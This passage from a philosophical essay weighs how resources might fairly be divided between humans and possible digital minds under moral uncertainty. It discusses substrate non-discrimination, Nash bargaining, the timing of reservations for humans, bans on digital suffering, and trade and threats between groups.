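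Opinions can also change. Smith and Sheatsley, in *American Attitudes toward Race Relations*, report that white support for integrated schools rose from 30% in 1942 to 90% in 1984. Proportional shares would have risen with that support, unless resources had been divided permanently. Excluded groups also campaigned for themselves. The Swiss Federal Archives' *Women's suffrage in Switzerland* describes a 1929 petition signed by 170,400 women and 78,800 men. Digital minds might never campaign. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people could design them never to complain, even about a bad kind of servitude. Low credence in their claims might then persist because nobody with a grievance would challenge it.

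### How far the charge of bias succeeds

These historical cases are persuasive partly because we now know which side was wrong. Impartialism about digital minds may itself be mistaken, and ignoring that possibility would also put real lives at risk. If computers feel nothing, giving them everything would ruin eight billion people and benefit nobody. Even if they do feel, humans may still have a special claim.

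Doubt does not justify ignoring digital minds, however. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain. The paper argues that even if someone thought Emma somewhat less likely than a human to have experiences, the objections to her treatment would still hold, because the risk of harming her would be far higher than the risks we let drinks companies or airlines impose on people. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that it would be wrong to lower an AI's wellbeing without some offsetting benefit. Both arguments are good reasons not to mistreat digital minds, but they do not show that digital minds should get nearly all the resources.

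Protecting humans can also require little sacrifice of impartialist value. A 1% human share reduces that value by 1%, and policy C reduces it by 0.01%. These losses are small only as proportions, since even 0.01% of the stock could sustain as much welfare as 100 million people have. But raising the human share from 1% to 90% on the saturating curve would add only about 0.001 to the human-favouring value, while removing digital welfare equal to that of 890 billion people. The charge of bias is therefore much stronger against proportional division without trade than against a Nash bargain that gives humans 1%. With linear values, the conflict is harder to resolve, because every percentage point humans give up lowers the human-favouring value by the same amount.

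The comparison with racism is most apt when humans get priority merely for being biological. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether such discrimination would be like espousing racial supremacy, and they suggest testing any arrangement against two principles. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in the material that implements them. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. A view on which an exact emulation of a human brain matters less because it runs on silicon, or because an engineer made it, fails this test.

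Other human-favouring views can be fair to digital minds, because equal moral status does not require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman note that parents can have special obligations to their own children while recognizing that other children have the same moral status. Partiality towards a community can be fair if digital minds can join it, and a property view can be fair if they can own things. A person-affecting view can be fair if it gives no more weight to creating humans than to creating digital minds. Digital minds may also differ from humans in ways that affect what we owe them, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that this would not excuse neglecting minds whose differences make their needs weightier than ours.

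The principles may also have exceptions. The philosopher Mary Ann Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's moral status, as they do for pets and babies. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because a process very like the one that created that person would have produced someone with typical abilities. On views like these, some humans might have a higher status than digital minds with the same experiences.

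Someone who accepts the principles should lower their credence in views that violate them. Suppose such views account for 0.6 of the 0.9 credence in human-favouring theories. If the decision-maker drops them and rescales the rest, the credence in impartialism rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The human share under proportional division falls from 90% to 75%. Under Nash bargaining from the worst-outcome point, with saturating values, the human share falls from 1.0% to 0.6%.

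### Before and after digital minds exist

A compromise that looks attractive before digital minds exist may be wrong to enforce afterwards. There is probably still time to make one. Shiller describes digital minds as largely hypothetical, and thinks current AI systems matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in a way that isn't obvious. But *AI Wellbeing* argues that one could reasonably think some current systems likely enough to have wellbeing that the risk of harming them matters.

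The effect of reserving resources for humans depends on when it is done. If people set aside 1% for humans before creating a digital population, some digital minds never come into existence, and on many views nobody is worse off. Once a digital population depends on all the resources, returning 1% to humans could mean shutting down minds that want to go on living. A fair compromise would therefore limit the digital population in advance, so that giving humans their share never requires ending a digital mind's life.

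Shulman and Bostrom test limits on digital minds' reproduction and voting power by asking whether we would accept similar limits for humans. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, unrestricted reproduction would soon bankrupt any welfare system, so parents might have to post a bond to cover each child's needs or apply for permits under a quota. If people could copy themselves, they might have to share their voting power with their copies. If we would accept these rules for humans, similar rules for digital minds would not be discriminatory.

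A lasting privilege for humans is harder to justify. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison supports a share that lets humans flourish, but offers little support for a 90% share on the saturating curve.

To keep the arrangement stable, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. Many people would object to engineering human children to have particular loyalties, but Shulman and Bostrom see two differences in the digital case. Parents can leave a child's inclinations to nature, whereas programmers may have to choose some set of motivations. An engineered preference might also conflict with the rest of a human personality, but a digital mind could be more unified. These are reasons to think engineering goodwill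 towards humans could be permissible. But a mind's approval is poor evidence that an arrangement is fair if someone designed the mind to approve of it. Bostrom and Shulman later warn that informed consent may not protect even AIs as capable as human adults, since one unusually compliant mind could copy itself to form an enormous exploited underclass.

### Extreme suffering

The worked case assumes that digital lives are good. If they are terrible, a procedure that prevents impartialism from determining the use of all the resources also gives less weight to impartialist reasons for preventing suffering. Suppose a decision-maker must choose whether to allow a profitable industrial process that would make digital minds suffer. They have a credence of 0.9 in a human-favouring theory, which slightly favours the process because it benefits humans, and 0.1 in impartialism, which condemns it. Under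 narrow variance normalization, they allow the process whether it would torment a hundred minds or a trillion. Under MEC, they ban it if the stakes are more than nine times as large under impartialism as under the human-favouring theory.

The process would also be wrong on many human-favouring theories. On asymmetric person-affecting views, there may be no duty to create happy lives, but there are strong reasons against creating lives that are not worth living. Shulman and Bostrom say that people with such views should accept large losses to existing humans to avoid creating digital minds with enormous negative welfare. If these views account for 0.5 of the 0.9 credence, the total credence against the process is 0.6. On some asymmetric views, the future's total welfare must also be above zero, which could be a reason to create happy digital minds to offset miserable ones.

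A ban may also do little harm to human interests. Humanity can thrive without producing extremely bad lives, so Shulman and Bostrom include measures against them in their compromise, even if humans lose something as a result. Nash bargaining can support this, depending on what else is being negotiated. Suppose a ban lowers the outcome's value from 1 to 0.99 on the human-favouring theory and raises it from 0 to 1 on the impartialist theory. If the ban is the only issue, and gains are measured from each theory's worst available outcome, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 90% chance of allowing the process. If the ban is part of a larger deal in which the worst outcome for humans is losing everything, the Nash solution is a certain ban. The decision-maker should therefore settle the ban and the division of resources together.

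Enforcing a ban could still be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds invisibly inside a private computer. They think society may need something like child protection services for digital minds, and the power to monitor any hardware that could house them. Humans might see that as a larger sacrifice than giving up a few percent of their resources.

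### One person's doubts and many people's disagreements

The delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so a decision-maker can forbid threats and assume the delegates keep their contracts. Real people who disagree about digital minds have their own property and political power and, unlike theories, can complain of unfair treatment. Caviola and Saad mention a fear that people will stay deeply divided over which computer systems have experiences and what humans owe them. Some researchers also fear that concern for AI systems will come at humans' expense, which would be especially bad if the systems felt nothing.

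In its 2016 case for worldview diversification, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) imagined people with different fundamental values choosing common principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whose values would have the most resources. They would probably agree that anyone with outsized resources should divide them between worldviews. This is a good argument that diversification is fair to the people who hold those values, but digital minds may not be among them. Suppose the parties also did not know whether they would be one of eight billion humans or one of a trillion digital minds. Each would have a 99% chance of being digital, and so good reason to demand a generous share for digital minds.

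Real groups can also trade. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a majority with common-sense values and a minority of total utilitarians. The majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way while the minority took every other accessible galaxy, giving both nearly everything they wanted. Likewise, a minority that cared about digital welfare could pay an indifferent majority to improve it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make such deals easier by enforcing contracts and finding agreements that benefit both sides.

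But if digital minds depended on trade, their security would depend on how wealthy their supporters were. Groups that value resources linearly also have much less to gain from trade, and such groups may be common. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. People who already gain little from extra wealth may still want to keep most of what they have.

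Threats could undo the gains from trade. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can extract resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat large numbers of animals. Someone could make the same threat with digital minds, which might take far fewer resources to create. If suffering counts 100 times as much as the happiness that the same resources could produce, carrying out threats with 1% of all resources would cancel out the good done with the other 99%. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with the correct moral view might lose most of their resources to extortion, because they would be less willing to make threats.

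Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats is worth a great deal of effort and some sacrifice. But they doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. Trade could also fail if a few people held all the power, or if a majority banned what a minority valued most. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is about 5–10% of what it could be. The summary sets aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, which MacAskill calls "a big caveat".
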